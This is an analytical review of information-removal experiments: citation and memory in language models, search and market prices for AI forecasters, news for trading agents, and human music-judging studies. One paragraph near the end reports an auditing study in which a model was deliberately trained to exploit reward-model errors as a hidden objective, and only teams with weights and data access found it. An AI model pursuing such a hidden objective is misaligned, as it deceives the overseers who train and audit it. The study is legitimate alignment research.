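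Models may cite best with longer passages than readers prefer. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) tested four models and found that their citations were worst when they had to cite single sentences and best when they cited paragraphs, partly because one sentence often can't support a statement alone. But people checking an answer by hand seem to prefer sentences, according to a user study cited in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025).

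### When the model already knows the answer

A language model can also answer from parametric memory, meaning what it knows from training. Suppose the model had read about the committee's decision in training and would give "12 March" a probability of 0.90 without any passages. Deleting all three would then lower the log-probability by only 0.09. So a low score can mean that a passage is irrelevant, that another passage repeats it, or that the model didn't need it. Testing larger groups of passages can reveal the duplicates, but no deletion from the prompt removes the memory. (A model asked to forecast past events may likewise remember how they turned out.)

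Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied the problem by adding knowledge to three language models through further training on cybersecurity texts. They wrote 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six segments of context, three from those texts and three from texts left out of the training. Then they compared how ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods ranked the segments before and after the extra training.

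The rankings changed a great deal. Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. Two random orderings of six segments would average about 0.33. Scores from the three methods that use the probability of the answer also shifted downward after training.

Trinh and colleagues treat these changes as failures, arguing that a segment that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned its content. But if the trained model no longer needs a segment, a measure of how much it relies on that segment's text should fall. The change is a failure only if the goal is to measure whether the knowledge in the segment matters, wherever the model got it. Trinh and colleagues make this distinction between text and knowledge themselves, and existing methods measure only the effect of the text.

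Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could show which segments came from the training texts. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. None of the methods was designed for this task, so they had to write rules for converting scores into predictions. The correct labels also record where a segment came from, but a model may read a fact from its prompt even if it has seen the same text in training.

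### Replacing a fact instead of deleting it

Deletion has trouble with memory because the passage and the memory give the same answer. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, make them disagree. Their method, counterfactual value substitution, works as follows:

1. Find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the passages but not in the question.
2. Replace it with a false number everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
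3. Ask the model the same question again.
4. If the new answer gives the false number, attribute the claim to the passages. If it repeats the original number, attribute the claim to memory. Discard the case if neither number appears, or if both do and the answer leaves it unclear which one it asserts.

For a question about the dates of the Seljuk Empire, the edited passages said 1866, but the model Qwen2.5-7B answered that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of the passages. Asked when Apple made the first iPhone, it gave the absurd date of June 29, 1967, which did come from the edited passages.

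Abbas and colleagues applied the method to 800 factual questions from the ASQA dataset, with five retrieved passages for each. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The percentages are based on 417 to 498 claims per model.

| Model | Claims from memory | 95% interval | Answers that objected to the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% | 0 |
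| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% | 140 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% | 5 |

Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, although the intervals for the three largest overlap. Llama-3.1-8B did so about twice as often as the Qwen model of similar size, so model family matters at least as much as size. The four models above 1.5 billion parameters attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for their other claims. In ordinary use the cited passage would probably contain the right number, so a reader who checked it would find nothing wrong.

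In the first version of their experiment, Abbas and colleagues replaced the number in the text of the passages but not in the titles. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might then give the year as 2029, and a model that read 2016 from the title seemed to have remembered it. They discovered the problem when human annotators disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, 15 of them for this reason. After they edited the titles and excluded numbers that appeared in the question, the rate of apparent remembering fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. On two other sets of questions, it fell from 14.7% to 4.5% and from 16.2% to 2.4%. The uncorrected rates had all been between 12% and 22%, and Abbas and colleagues had at first taken this similarity as evidence of a stable phenomenon.

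In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model repeated the false number but added that it might be wrong. When asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, for example, it gave the edited date, December 20, 2029, and added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. Abbas and colleagues attribute these claims to the passages because the answers assert the false number. Excluding these claims would raise the model's rate of claims from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%.

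Human judges tended to classify such cases differently. Three annotators classified 120 of this model's answers without seeing the automatic labels. Their majority verdict differed from the label for 20 answers. In 18 of those, they attributed a claim to memory that the method had attributed to the passages. Most of these answers followed the passage while objecting to it.

The rate also depends on how far the altered number is from the true one. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, 4.6% of the claims from Qwen2.5-7B came from memory. The rate was 8.2% for the usual change of 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for a change of 120 to 200 years. It is reasonable to reject a date that is two centuries off, so they suggest that the method actually measures resistance to contradicting evidence. Using four worked examples in the prompt instead of none also raised the rate, from 5.4% to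 12.6%.

After an investigator deletes a passage, the model can reach the same answer from another passage or from memory, and the investigator can't tell which it used. Substitution avoids this problem by changing every copy of a fact in the passages, so no duplicate is left to supply the original answer. Because the passages then give a different number from the model's memory, the answer shows which one the model followed.

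But the new answer shows what the model does when the passages conflict with its memory. In the original prompt the two agreed, and a model that follows an edited passage may still have relied on its memory the first time. Substitution also doesn't show which passage mattered, since it edits all of them, and editing just one would make the passages contradict each other. It also requires a fact that can be replaced. About 70% of the answers to ASQA questions contained a suitable number, compared with 16.5% for a set of questions that call for long explanations. In about a fifth of the suitable ASQA cases, the new answer contained neither the original number nor its replacement.

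### Detecting memory without editing the passages

Editing the passages and generating a second answer is too slow for routine use. Abbas and colleagues therefore used their labels to test whether faster methods could identify which claims came from the model's memory. They scored these methods by AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC in the medical imaging studies, so random guessing scores 0.5 here too.

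| Method | Mean AUROC over six models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the disputed token with and without the passages | 0.79 | 0.697–0.877 |
| Compare the whole sentence with and without the passages | 0.70 | 0.619–0.751 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.61 | 0.541–0.667 |
| Check whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 | 0.452–0.553 |

Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite only on Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 0.507, no better than guessing. They argue that deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer at once and doesn't force a choice between them. If other passages or the model's memory can make up for the missing text, the claim's probability hardly falls, whichever source it came from.

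The best method compares the model's uncertainty with and without the passages, but only for the disputed token, the piece of text that contains the number. If the passages make little difference because the model was already confident, the claim is more likely to come from memory. Comparing uncertainty over the whole sentence dilutes this signal with about a dozen other tokens.

The result for the support check is weaker evidence than it looks. Abbas and colleagues attribute the check's failure to how models choose citations. A model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with it, so the citation passes the check. That is a good argument about ordinary use, but in this experiment the edited passages contradicted the claims from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed number for none of the 35 claims from memory and for 96.5% of the cited claims from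 the passages. A program that compared the numbers would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the language models that ran the check must have failed to detect the contradictions.

The token comparison isn't ready for use either, because it requires knowing which number is in dispute. When Abbas and colleagues instead scored every number in the answer and took the most suspicious, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668. On every model, fewer than half of the claims the method flagged came from memory.

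A deeper problem is that the comparison detects whether a model can answer from memory, which doesn't show that it did. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any passages for 220 of its claims, but it still followed the edited passages in 191 of them. The number came from memory in 13.2% of the 220 claims, compared with 2.9% of the 205 claims for which the model couldn't produce it without passages. Among the 220 claims, the AUROC was only 0.651.

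When a passage in the prompt agrees with the model's memory, the output looks the same whichever one produced it. Examining the model's internal states might help. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compare these states with and without the passage in the prompt. For each of nine models, they took 250 short Wikipedia passages, half from before March 2017, which they assumed had been in the training data, and half from after February 2018, which they assumed had not. Their classifier distinguished the two groups with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.95, while methods based on the probability of the passage's text reached 0.55 to 0.60. The comparison isn't quite even, because those methods didn't use the contrast between prompts with and without the passage.

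The dates raise a more serious doubt, because all nine models came out years after 2018 and may have trained on many of the later passages too. The classifier could also partly be detecting the age of the text. Matching the two groups by topic changed the AUC by less than 0.06 on the three models tested, so a difference in subject matter is a less likely explanation. The signal collapsed on a second benchmark, which Yu and colleagues describe as confounded by subject area.

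Even a perfect version of this classifier would detect only whether a model had seen a passage in training, and Yu and colleagues stress that it doesn't certify which source a particular answer used. A model can have a fact in memory and still answer from the prompt, as Qwen2.5-7B did when it gave the iPhone's release date as 1967.

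## What does removing news, search or market prices show about AI forecasters?

Two studies in 2024 found no benefit from giving language models search, according to *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025). In one, the best language-model forecaster didn't use search, and adding it made forecasts less accurate. The other found no evidence that internet access helped. These results are unexpected. When an event happens after a model's training data end, the data don't contain the outcome and the model needs recent information to forecast it, so removing search should make its forecasts much worse.

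Alur and colleagues built a forecaster that combines the forecasts of several copies of OpenAI's o3 model. They offer two explanations for the earlier results. The search tools may have been too crude, and the forecasters' prompts often included market prices, which already reflect much of the news.

To examine search quality, they compared two commercial search services on ForecastBench, a collection of yes-or-no questions about future events. In one arrangement, the model wrote three queries at the start, while in the other it could keep searching after reading the first results.

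| Search | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1230 |
| Service B, three queries | 0.1217 |
| Service B, repeated searches | 0.1182 |
| Service A, three queries | 0.1174 |
| Service A, repeated searches | 0.1140 |

Removing the worst of these search tools raises the Brier score by 0.001, and removing the best raises it by 0.009. The effect of removing search therefore depends heavily on the tool, and the 2024 forecasters may have had tools that found little useful information.

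### Crossing search with market prices

To test the other explanation, Alur and colleagues ran their forecaster with and without search, and with and without the market price, on the 76 ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets. When they withheld the price, they also blocked the main prediction-market websites.

| Brier score | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
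| With search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

Search lowers the error by 0.031 without the market price and by 0.028 with it. The price lowers the error by 0.013 without search and by 0.010 with it. The effects are almost additive, since the reductions from each source alone add up to 0.044 and both sources together lower the error by 0.041. The scores have only three decimals, so rounding could account for much of the 0.003 gap. Search cuts the error by 27% with or without the price, so in relative terms the effects don't overlap.

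Alur and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the price strongly reduces the effect of search. Their reason is that the price closes about 42% of the gap between the forecaster with no search and the one with search (0.013/0.031). But this figure only compares how much each source helps on its own, and it would be the same if they shared no information. If the price supplied 42% of what search supplies, search would add only 0.018 for a forecaster that already had the price, but it added 0.028.

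The information in news and prices may overlap more than this forecaster's scores suggest, because the forecaster made poor use of the price when it couldn't search. With the price and no search it scored 0.103, worse than the 0.096 from copying the market price on these questions. If it had copied the price whenever it couldn't search, adding search to the price would have improved the score by only 0.096 − 0.075 = 0.021, about a third less than search improved it without the price.

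These estimates are imprecise because they come from only 76 questions. On the same questions, the market and a panel of superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records) differed by 0.022, and even that difference had a *p*-value of 0.069. We therefore can't tell from the table whether including the price reduces the value of search by a tenth, by a third, or not at all. But search still gave an improvement of 0.028 with the price present, which is evidence against the idea that prices in the prompt hid the value of search in 2024. Crude search tools are a more likely explanation for the 2024 result.

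### Forecasts that have already used the price

Alur and colleagues also tested whether their forecasts and the market prices contain different information by finding the weighted average of the two with the lowest Brier score. On the 76 questions, the rounded weights were 0.87 for the forecast and 0.14 for the price. They concluded that the price adds nothing to their system's forecasts.

However, the forecast in this calculation had probably used the price already, because its score of 0.075 matches that of the forecaster with search and the price, while the forecaster with search alone scored 0.085. Suppose the forecaster had formed its own view from the news and then given 60% weight to that view and 40% to the price. A weight of 0.87 on the forecast would give its own view only 0.87 × 0.6 = 0.52 of the final average, and the price would get the other 0.48. A low weight for the price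 therefore shows that the forecast gains little from adding the price a second time. The earlier table, where the price lowered the error by 0.010, is a better guide to what the price contributes. The price's weight is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.58.

On a harder set of 1,610 questions from 322 heavily traded markets, the price scored 0.111 and the forecaster 0.126. The best weighted average of the two gave the forecaster a third of the weight and scored 0.106. This average beat the price alone, which suggests that the forecasts contain something the price lacks, even if the forecaster had seen these prices too.

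*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared a forecaster that had both search and the market price with a baseline that copied the price. The comparison estimates how much search and a language model together add to the price. On 200 market questions, the forecaster's Brier score was about 0.026 and the baseline's about 0.034 (lower is better). The difference wasn't statistically significant, and all of it came from one of the two batches of 100 questions.

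Withholding a price completely is also difficult. Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, forecast whether announced takeovers will go through. The market's forecast can be worked out from the share price. If a share will be worth $50 when the deal closes and $30 if it collapses, a price of $46 implies a probability of (46 − 30)/(50 − 30) = 80%. Jajal and colleagues point out that some of their system's documents mention share prices or comment on the deal, so the system can pick up the market's view from them. When they limited the system to what they call the Deal Card, its Brier score, weighted so that each outcome counts equally, got worse by 0.021. That loss would include the effect of removing any market opinion in the other documents. Still, the system's forecasts had a correlation of only 0.36 with the market's, so it didn't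 simply copy the market.

Blocking prediction-market websites has the same limitation, because a news article can quote the odds.

### Information from after the forecast date

Most of these experiments are backtests, in which researchers ask about events that have already happened and try to show the forecaster only what was available on an earlier date. Information from after that date can distort an ablation in either direction. If the outcome is in the model's training data, the model can answer without searching, so search looks less valuable than it is. Search looks more valuable than it is when it returns text from after the forecast date.

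Date filters don't reliably prevent this. Alur and colleagues used a search service to look up a company's shares as of July 21, 2024, and got a price from July 2025, taken from a live display on an old page. A search about a chess player, with the same date limit, returned a Wikipedia page with his results from December 2024.

An error of even a few hours in the timing of news can make a losing trading rule look profitable. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad earnings news. When the test matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When it used the time of publication and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07%. Companies often announce earnings after the market closes, so matching by date let the rule trade at a price from before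 the announcement.

To estimate how often their own searches leaked, Alur and colleagues had a language model flag suspicious results and then checked 502 results by hand. They put the share of leaking results at about 1.65%. The true share may be slightly higher, because 9 of the 421 results that the model had passed turned out to be leaks, which is 2.1%. They then ran two checks on the forecaster's score:

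- Removing every flagged response changed the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161.
- Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags changed it to 0.1166.

The larger change is less than a tenth of the best search tool's gain of 0.009, so the flagged leaks can't explain most of that gain. But neither check covers leaks that the model failed to flag, and it missed 9 of the 25 leaks in the hand-checked sample.

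A low average leak rate can also hide a serious problem with a particular model. When Alur and colleagues ran their system with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, it scored 0.1076 on the heavily traded markets, which would have beaten the market price. But about 17% of its searches had leaked, affecting 57% of the questions.

Even a small share of leaking results can affect many questions. Murphy used a second language model to remove leaks before the forecaster saw them. A later audit flagged 1.5% of the remaining results as leaks, and these appeared in 14 of the 76 questions that involved a web search. The filter also removed 30% of the clean results. Filtering strictly enough to stop leaks therefore also removes some legitimate news, so the ablation measures the value of a weaker search tool.

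Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, estimated how much leaked information influences models' forecasts. They split each model's explanation into separate claims, used Shapley values to weight each claim by its effect on the forecast, and counted a claim as leaked if nobody could have known it at the time. For 827 questions about events after the models' training data ended, leaked claims carried less than 1% of the weight without search and 17 to 19% with date-filtered search. The share fell to 3 to 4% when a program checked the date of each claim and discarded the leaked ones.

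They also measured accuracy on 1,942 older questions, whose outcomes might have been in the models' training data. The table shows how much search lowered the Brier score on these questions.

| Model | Gain from search, claims unchecked | Gain from search, claims checked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.049 | 0.040 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.003 | −0.001 |

Checking the claims reduced the gain by about a fifth for the first model and two fifths for the second, and eliminated the third model's very small gain. Some of that reduction may have come from discarding sound claims along with leaked ones.

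The safest way to prevent leaks is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues gave their forecaster questions from open markets and withheld the prices. On the 64 markets that closed within the next eleven days, the forecaster scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Search improved the score by 0.261, more than eight times its gain in the backtest on market questions, so leaks are not the only reason search helps.

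The size of the difference needs careful interpretation, however. Without search, the forecaster did worse than if it had answered 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. Its confident mistakes account for 0.111 of the 0.261 difference, and its training data had ended more than a year earlier. Questions that close within days also tend to depend on very recent news.

### When more news makes forecasts worse

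In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) replaced the web with a fixed archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments, because web pages change. For each of 216 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, a forecaster could read only posts from before a cutoff date, typically about three weeks before the market closed. They tested nine open models with up to 32 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the best current systems.

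Access to the archive lowered the Brier score of eight of the nine models. The largest relative improvement was for Qwen3-32B, from 0.234 to 0.179. The number of models that clearly did better than a constant forecast of 50% rose from three without the archive to six with it. Some of the archive's measured value therefore came from correcting forecasts that were worse than a constant 50%.

Ye and colleagues also chose their questions in a way that favours the archive. A language model that had been given each outcome searched the archive for evidence on both sides, and they kept only questions for which it found strong evidence. The posts existed before the cutoff or close to it, but a forecaster working in real time wouldn't know which questions had such evidence. The average gain is therefore probably larger than it would be on questions chosen without knowledge of the outcome.

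The differences between topics are more informative. Ye and colleagues counted how many wrong forecasts the archive corrected and how many correct ones it spoiled, adding up the results of eight models:

| Topic | Corrected minus spoiled |
|---|---|
| Sports | +16 |
| Awards | +12 |
| Trading and commodities | +7 |
| Elections and politics | −7 |
| Entertainment | −31 |

Most of the entertainment questions asked whether a particular song would top the American charts, and the answer was nearly always "no". Without the archive, the models usually gave low probabilities and were right. With it, they found enthusiastic posts from fans and treated the excitement as evidence. Retrieval helped when people had already discussed the facts that would decide the question, but hurt when they had only speculated.

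Here too, the choice of score affects whether the archive appears useful or harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B, the archive reduced the share of correct answers from 66% to 60% but improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.230. The model made more mistakes but was less confident when it made them.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found a similar split with news articles. They ran two small models on 500 ForecastBench questions, of which only 15% resolved "yes". Access to the news raised the models' AUC, which measures how well a forecaster ranks the questions, but worsened their Brier score.

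| Forecaster | Brier score | AUC | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no news | 0.159 | 0.707 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news | 0.250 | 0.722 | 49% |
| Hermes-3-8B, no news | 0.192 | 0.719 | 42% |
| Hermes-3-8B, news | 0.226 | 0.750 | 48% |

The news seems to have contained some useful information, since it helped the models tell likely events from unlikely ones. But it also raised their probabilities, which were already far too high. By the Brier score, both models do better without the news, as would the forecaster who overreacts to headlines. When Lu and Zhang told the Qwen model to pay more attention to base rates and also gave it fewer, more relevant articles, its Brier score with news improved to 0.184, which was still worse than its score without news.

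They also added a placebo of five articles per question that covered the right topic but didn't favour either answer. These raised the Qwen model's average forecast by another 4 percentage points and worsened its Brier score from 0.250 to 0.272. Some of the effect of news on this forecaster therefore comes from the mere presence of articles on the subject. The study mainly tested fabricated articles that argued for one answer, and those moved the forecasts much further.

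### Removing news from trading agents

News can improve a forecast and still be worthless to a trader. A share price usually moves as soon as important news comes out, so a trader who reads it later can profit only from whatever the price doesn't yet reflect. Trading experiments therefore measure what news adds to the information already in the price, and a result near zero doesn't mean the news is uninformative.

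In *STOCKBENCH*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) let language models trade 20 large American stocks from March to June 2025. They then removed the news, and then the fundamentals as well (figures such as a company's dividend and its share price relative to its earnings). The table shows the returns over the four months.

| Inputs | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9% | −1.2% |
| Without news | 1.4% | −1.2% |
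| Without news and fundamentals | 0.6% | −3.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that both sources play an important role. But the returns of identical agents varied from run to run, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points for Kimi-K2 and 3.9 for GPT-OSS-120B. If each condition had three runs, as in the main experiment, the standard errors of the differences would be about 1.4 and 3.2 points. None of the losses in the table is that large. Removing the news lowered Kimi-K2's return by half a point and did not lower GPT-OSS-120B's. With all its inputs, GPT-OSS-120B had an average return of −1.2% in this experiment, −0.9% in the main results and −0.4% in another comparison, a wider spread than the supposed effect of news.

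The order of removal also limits the conclusion. Chen and colleagues never removed the fundamentals while leaving the news in place, so the experiment can't show how much an agent would lose if it had the news but not the fundamentals.

Wang ran a larger test, with 56 stocks in three periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and most of 2026. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, traded each period three times with the correct headlines, three times with no headlines, and three times with other companies' headlines. Wang hid the companies' names and the dates because the models might remember what had happened. When GPT-5.6 Luna was asked to recall how individual stocks had moved in 2022, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements.

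| Change | Difference in total return, in points | Difference in five-day return per decision, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No headlines | −0.3 (−3.4 to +2.7) | +0.09 (−0.08 to +0.24) |
| Other companies' headlines | −2.2 (−5.3 to +1.1) | +0.15 (−0.05 to +0.38) |

All four intervals include zero, which Wang takes to mean that the agents did as well without the news. But the intervals for total return are more than six points wide, so they can't rule out an effect as small as the half point in StockBench, and the two studies don't contradict each other. The figures for single decisions are more precise, and suggest that the right headlines improved an average decision by no more than about 0.08 points over five days.

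The results for risk are also less clear than they seem. The agents' worst five-day loss was 0.8 points larger without headlines (interval 0.2 to 1.5) and 0.6 points larger with other companies' headlines (interval −0.4 to 1.4). Wang concludes that having headlines reduced this loss but that their content didn't matter. If so, swapping the headlines should have made almost no difference, but the estimated effect is nearly as large as the one for removing them. Eighteen pairs of runs are too few to tell whether the content mattered. The worst five-day loss was also the only one of seven risk measures that clearly changed when the headlines were removed.

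The agents used the news, citing it as a reason for 29% of their decisions. Without headlines, GPT-5.6 Luna kept 14 percentage points more of its money in stocks, while Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 6 points less. Averaging the two models hides most of this change because they moved in opposite directions.

Prices could also stand in for the missing headlines, since the agents could still see that a stock's price had fallen after bad news. With headlines, the agents sold 31.4% of the stocks they held that had just had bad news. When Wang hid the headlines, they still sold 31.2% of such stocks, compared with 23.7% of their other holdings.

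## What does removing information show about human judgement?

When Wang hid the headlines from a trading agent, the agent began each run with no memory of them. A human forecaster can't start afresh like this. If she has seen a market price of 80% for a bill passing, her next forecast for that bill will probably still be near 80% even after the investigator hides the price.

People also react to the removal itself. A forecaster who finds a blank where the price should be may guess what it was, or wonder why someone has hidden it. She may also change her strategy, for example by reading articles she would have skipped if she had the price. How well she adapts depends on how much time and practice she gets, so her loss, like a language model's, may lie between the frozen and the refitted figures.

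### The same people or different people

An investigator can compare the same people with and without a source (a within-person design), or give the source to one group and withhold it from another (a between-group design). The within-person design is more precise because differences in skill between people cancel out of the comparison. Suppose 40 forecasters answer 50 questions each. Their Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 from question to question, and their long-run averages have a standard deviation of 0.04 because some forecasters are better than others. If 20 of them get the news and 20 don't, the standard error of the difference is 0.017. If all 40 answer half of their questions with the news and half without it, the standard error falls to 0.011.

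The design that gives this precision also allows carry-over from one condition to the other. Investigators often have half of the people start with the source and half without it, which balances the effects of practice and tiredness but not those of memory. A forecaster who reads in the first half of a session that the coalition is collapsing still knows it in the second half, whereas someone who starts without the news has none to carry over. Rotating the cases helps, so that everyone works both with and without the news but nobody sees the same bill twice. Even then, the news about one bill must reveal little about the others.

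Between-group designs avoid carry-over, but the groups may differ in skill. Random assignment makes large groups similar on average but does little for very small ones. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Four teams who didn't know this then searched the model for a hidden objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

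The fourth team differed from the others in its members as well as its access, so the comparison is not a clean ablation of access. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be this one. A refitted ablation with one training run per condition has a similar problem. The teams couldn't swap levels of access and repeat the exercise, because a team that knows the objective can't search for it again. Measuring the value of access would take several teams at each level, or a new model with a new objective for every round. It would also take separate conditions for the weights and the training data, since the fourth team lacked both.

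### Picking the winner of a music competition

In *Sight over Sound in the Judgment of Music Performance*, Chia-Jung Tsay (2013) asked people to pick the winners of ten classical music competitions from six-second clips of the three finalists in each. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. *When eyes outvote ears* (Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez, 2026) summarises the experiments. In the third experiment, 185 people with little or no experience of classical music each got one version of the clips. They were right 46.4% of the time with silent video, 28.8% with sound alone and 35.4% with video and sound together.

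People who saw only the silent video scored 13.1 percentage points above guessing, and those who heard only the sound scored 4.5 points below it. Removing the picture from video with sound lowers the score by 6.6 points, but removing the sound raises it by 11.0. In another of Tsay's experiments, each person judged both silent and sound-only clips, and the gap between the two was 27 points instead of 18. Carry-over from one type of clip to the other could have widened the gap, but the difference between the experiments may also be chance.

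People with both video and sound scored 35.4%, which is closer to the score for sound alone than to the score for silent video. The pattern is clearer among professional musicians, who scored 47.0% with silent video, 25.7% with sound and 29.5% with both. Tsay concluded that "people actually depend primarily on visual information", a claim The Conversation quotes and calls misleading. If that were so, people with both sources should have scored about as well as people with silent video. A simpler reading is that people who can hear the music go by the sound, and would have guessed more winners without it. The scores can't settle this, because two groups can be equally accurate while choosing different performers. A better test would compare which performers each group chose.

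Later researchers repeated the experiment. Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018), in *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, reused the clips from nine of Tsay's ten sets of finalists and then tried new material. Samma, Honda and Fujii (2025), in *Sight-over-sound effect depends on interaction...*, used recordings of Japanese high school brass bands, and Vogt and colleagues used violinists.

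| Experiment | Sound only | Silent video | Both | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay, Experiment 3 | 28.8% | 46.4% | 35.4% | 33.3% |
| Mehr and colleagues, Tsay's clips | 29.7% | 38.7% | 36.4% | 33.3% |
| Mehr and colleagues, new clips | 44.6% | 51.1% | 42.6% | 50% |
| Mehr and colleagues, winners and early losers | 68.4% | 45.2% | 63.6% | 50% |
| Samma and colleagues, brass bands | 35.6% | 40.9% | 35.5% | 33.3% |
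| Vogt and colleagues, violinists | 35.1% | 50.5% | 38.0% | 33.3% |

With Tsay's clips, people again did better than chance with silent video and worse than chance with sound alone. The most surprising original finding, that people do better without the sound than with it, is less secure. The gap between silent video and video with sound shrank from 11.0 points to 2.3 (standard error about 2.2).

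With new clips, people who saw silent video did no better than chance. Mehr and colleagues had also changed the task from three performers to two, so they can't tell which change was responsible. But Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023) reanalysed these data and found that people still did significantly better with silent video than with sound. Whether the effect disappeared therefore depends on whether one compares silent video with guessing or with sound.

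In their last experiment, Mehr and colleagues paired each winner with a musician whom the judges had eliminated in an earlier round. With these pairs, people did well with sound and no better than chance with silent video. Finalists of an international competition all play extremely well, so six-second recordings of them may sound too similar to tell apart, but sound becomes useful when one player is plainly better.

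The size of the quality gap can't fully explain why people judge poorly by ear. In a 2014 study, Tsay paired clips of leading orchestras with clips of regional or university ones, which should be easy to tell apart by ear. People were right 53.0% of the time with sound alone, about the same as guessing, and 64.3% of the time with silent video. Perhaps a grand hall or an expensive recording showed viewers which orchestra was better.

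### Which listeners and which clips

Mehr and colleagues pointed out that Tsay's clips differed in camera angle and in how much of the performer they showed. Samma and colleagues reduced such differences. Within each set, three bands played the same passage of the same piece, filmed from similar angles, and all the bands had won gold awards in their regional competition. The three versions of the clips did not differ significantly across all 301 participants (*p* = .07), but the results varied with the participants' musical background:

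| Participants | Sound only | Silent video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brass band musicians | 39.4% | 37.1% | 36.6% |
| Other musicians | 29.4% | 49.5% | 31.6% |
| Non-musicians | 35.7% | 43.2% | 37.9% |

Brass band musicians did better than chance with sound alone, presumably because they know what to listen for. Silent video was 20 points ahead of sound for other musicians but 2 points behind for brass band musicians, and this 22-point difference is about four times its standard error. Samma and colleagues conclude that silent video had no advantage over sound for non-musicians, but it was 7 points ahead, with a standard error of about 5. Only 52 non-musicians took part, too few to rule out either no effect or a large one.

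Vogt and colleagues also matched the music and the camera work. They used clips of 16 to 25 seconds from the semi-finals of four violin competitions, each of which included the eventual winner. Each of their 104 participants judged two competitions with sound and picture, and the other two once by sound and once by silent video. They could therefore compare each person's judgements across formats without anyone seeing or hearing the same recording twice. An opinion could carry over from a sound clip to a silent one only if the participant worked out which violinist had made which sound.

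Participants did much better with silent video, so differences in repertoire and camera angle can't fully explain Tsay's result. (The score for sound works out to 32.7% from the paper's table of comparisons, instead of the stated 35.1%, but both are close to chance.) The study was large enough to detect an effect as large as Tsay's, but had only an even chance of detecting one as small as in the replication by Mehr and colleagues. Results for ensembles have been harder to repeat. Tsay's non-experts picked the winning group 46 to 55% of the time from silent video of the whole ensemble, whereas the 96 novices in *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips* picked it 35.0% of the time from the same clips.

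The small number of competitions limits all of these studies. If everyone preferred the same violinist in each competition, for reasons unrelated to the jury's verdict, then all participants would be right or wrong together. The overall score would typically differ from the 33% expected by chance by 24 percentage points with four competitions, and by 15 with ten. Real participants agree less than this, so the error is smaller, but adding participants doesn't remove it. This error could also explain why people sometimes score below chance. If the clips happen to make the losers sound better, people who listen carefully will be wrong more often than people who guess.

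Every score in these experiments measures how well people predict a jury's verdict from clips that a researcher chose. None of the experiments separately measured how well the musicians played. In WGBH's *How to win that music competition send a video* (2013), Tsay infers that the judges gave too much weight to what they saw, because people who only saw the performers could guess the verdict. But musicians who play well may also look more involved in the music, in which case silent video would help predict the verdict even of a jury that only listened. The experiments may also have overstated the value of sight if the clips came from visually striking moments, as Mehr and colleagues suggest.

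These experiments removed information only from the participants, not from the jury. To find out how much a jury relies on sight, an investigator would need comparable juries to judge the same complete performances with and without a screen in front of the musicians.

### Hiding a defendant's race

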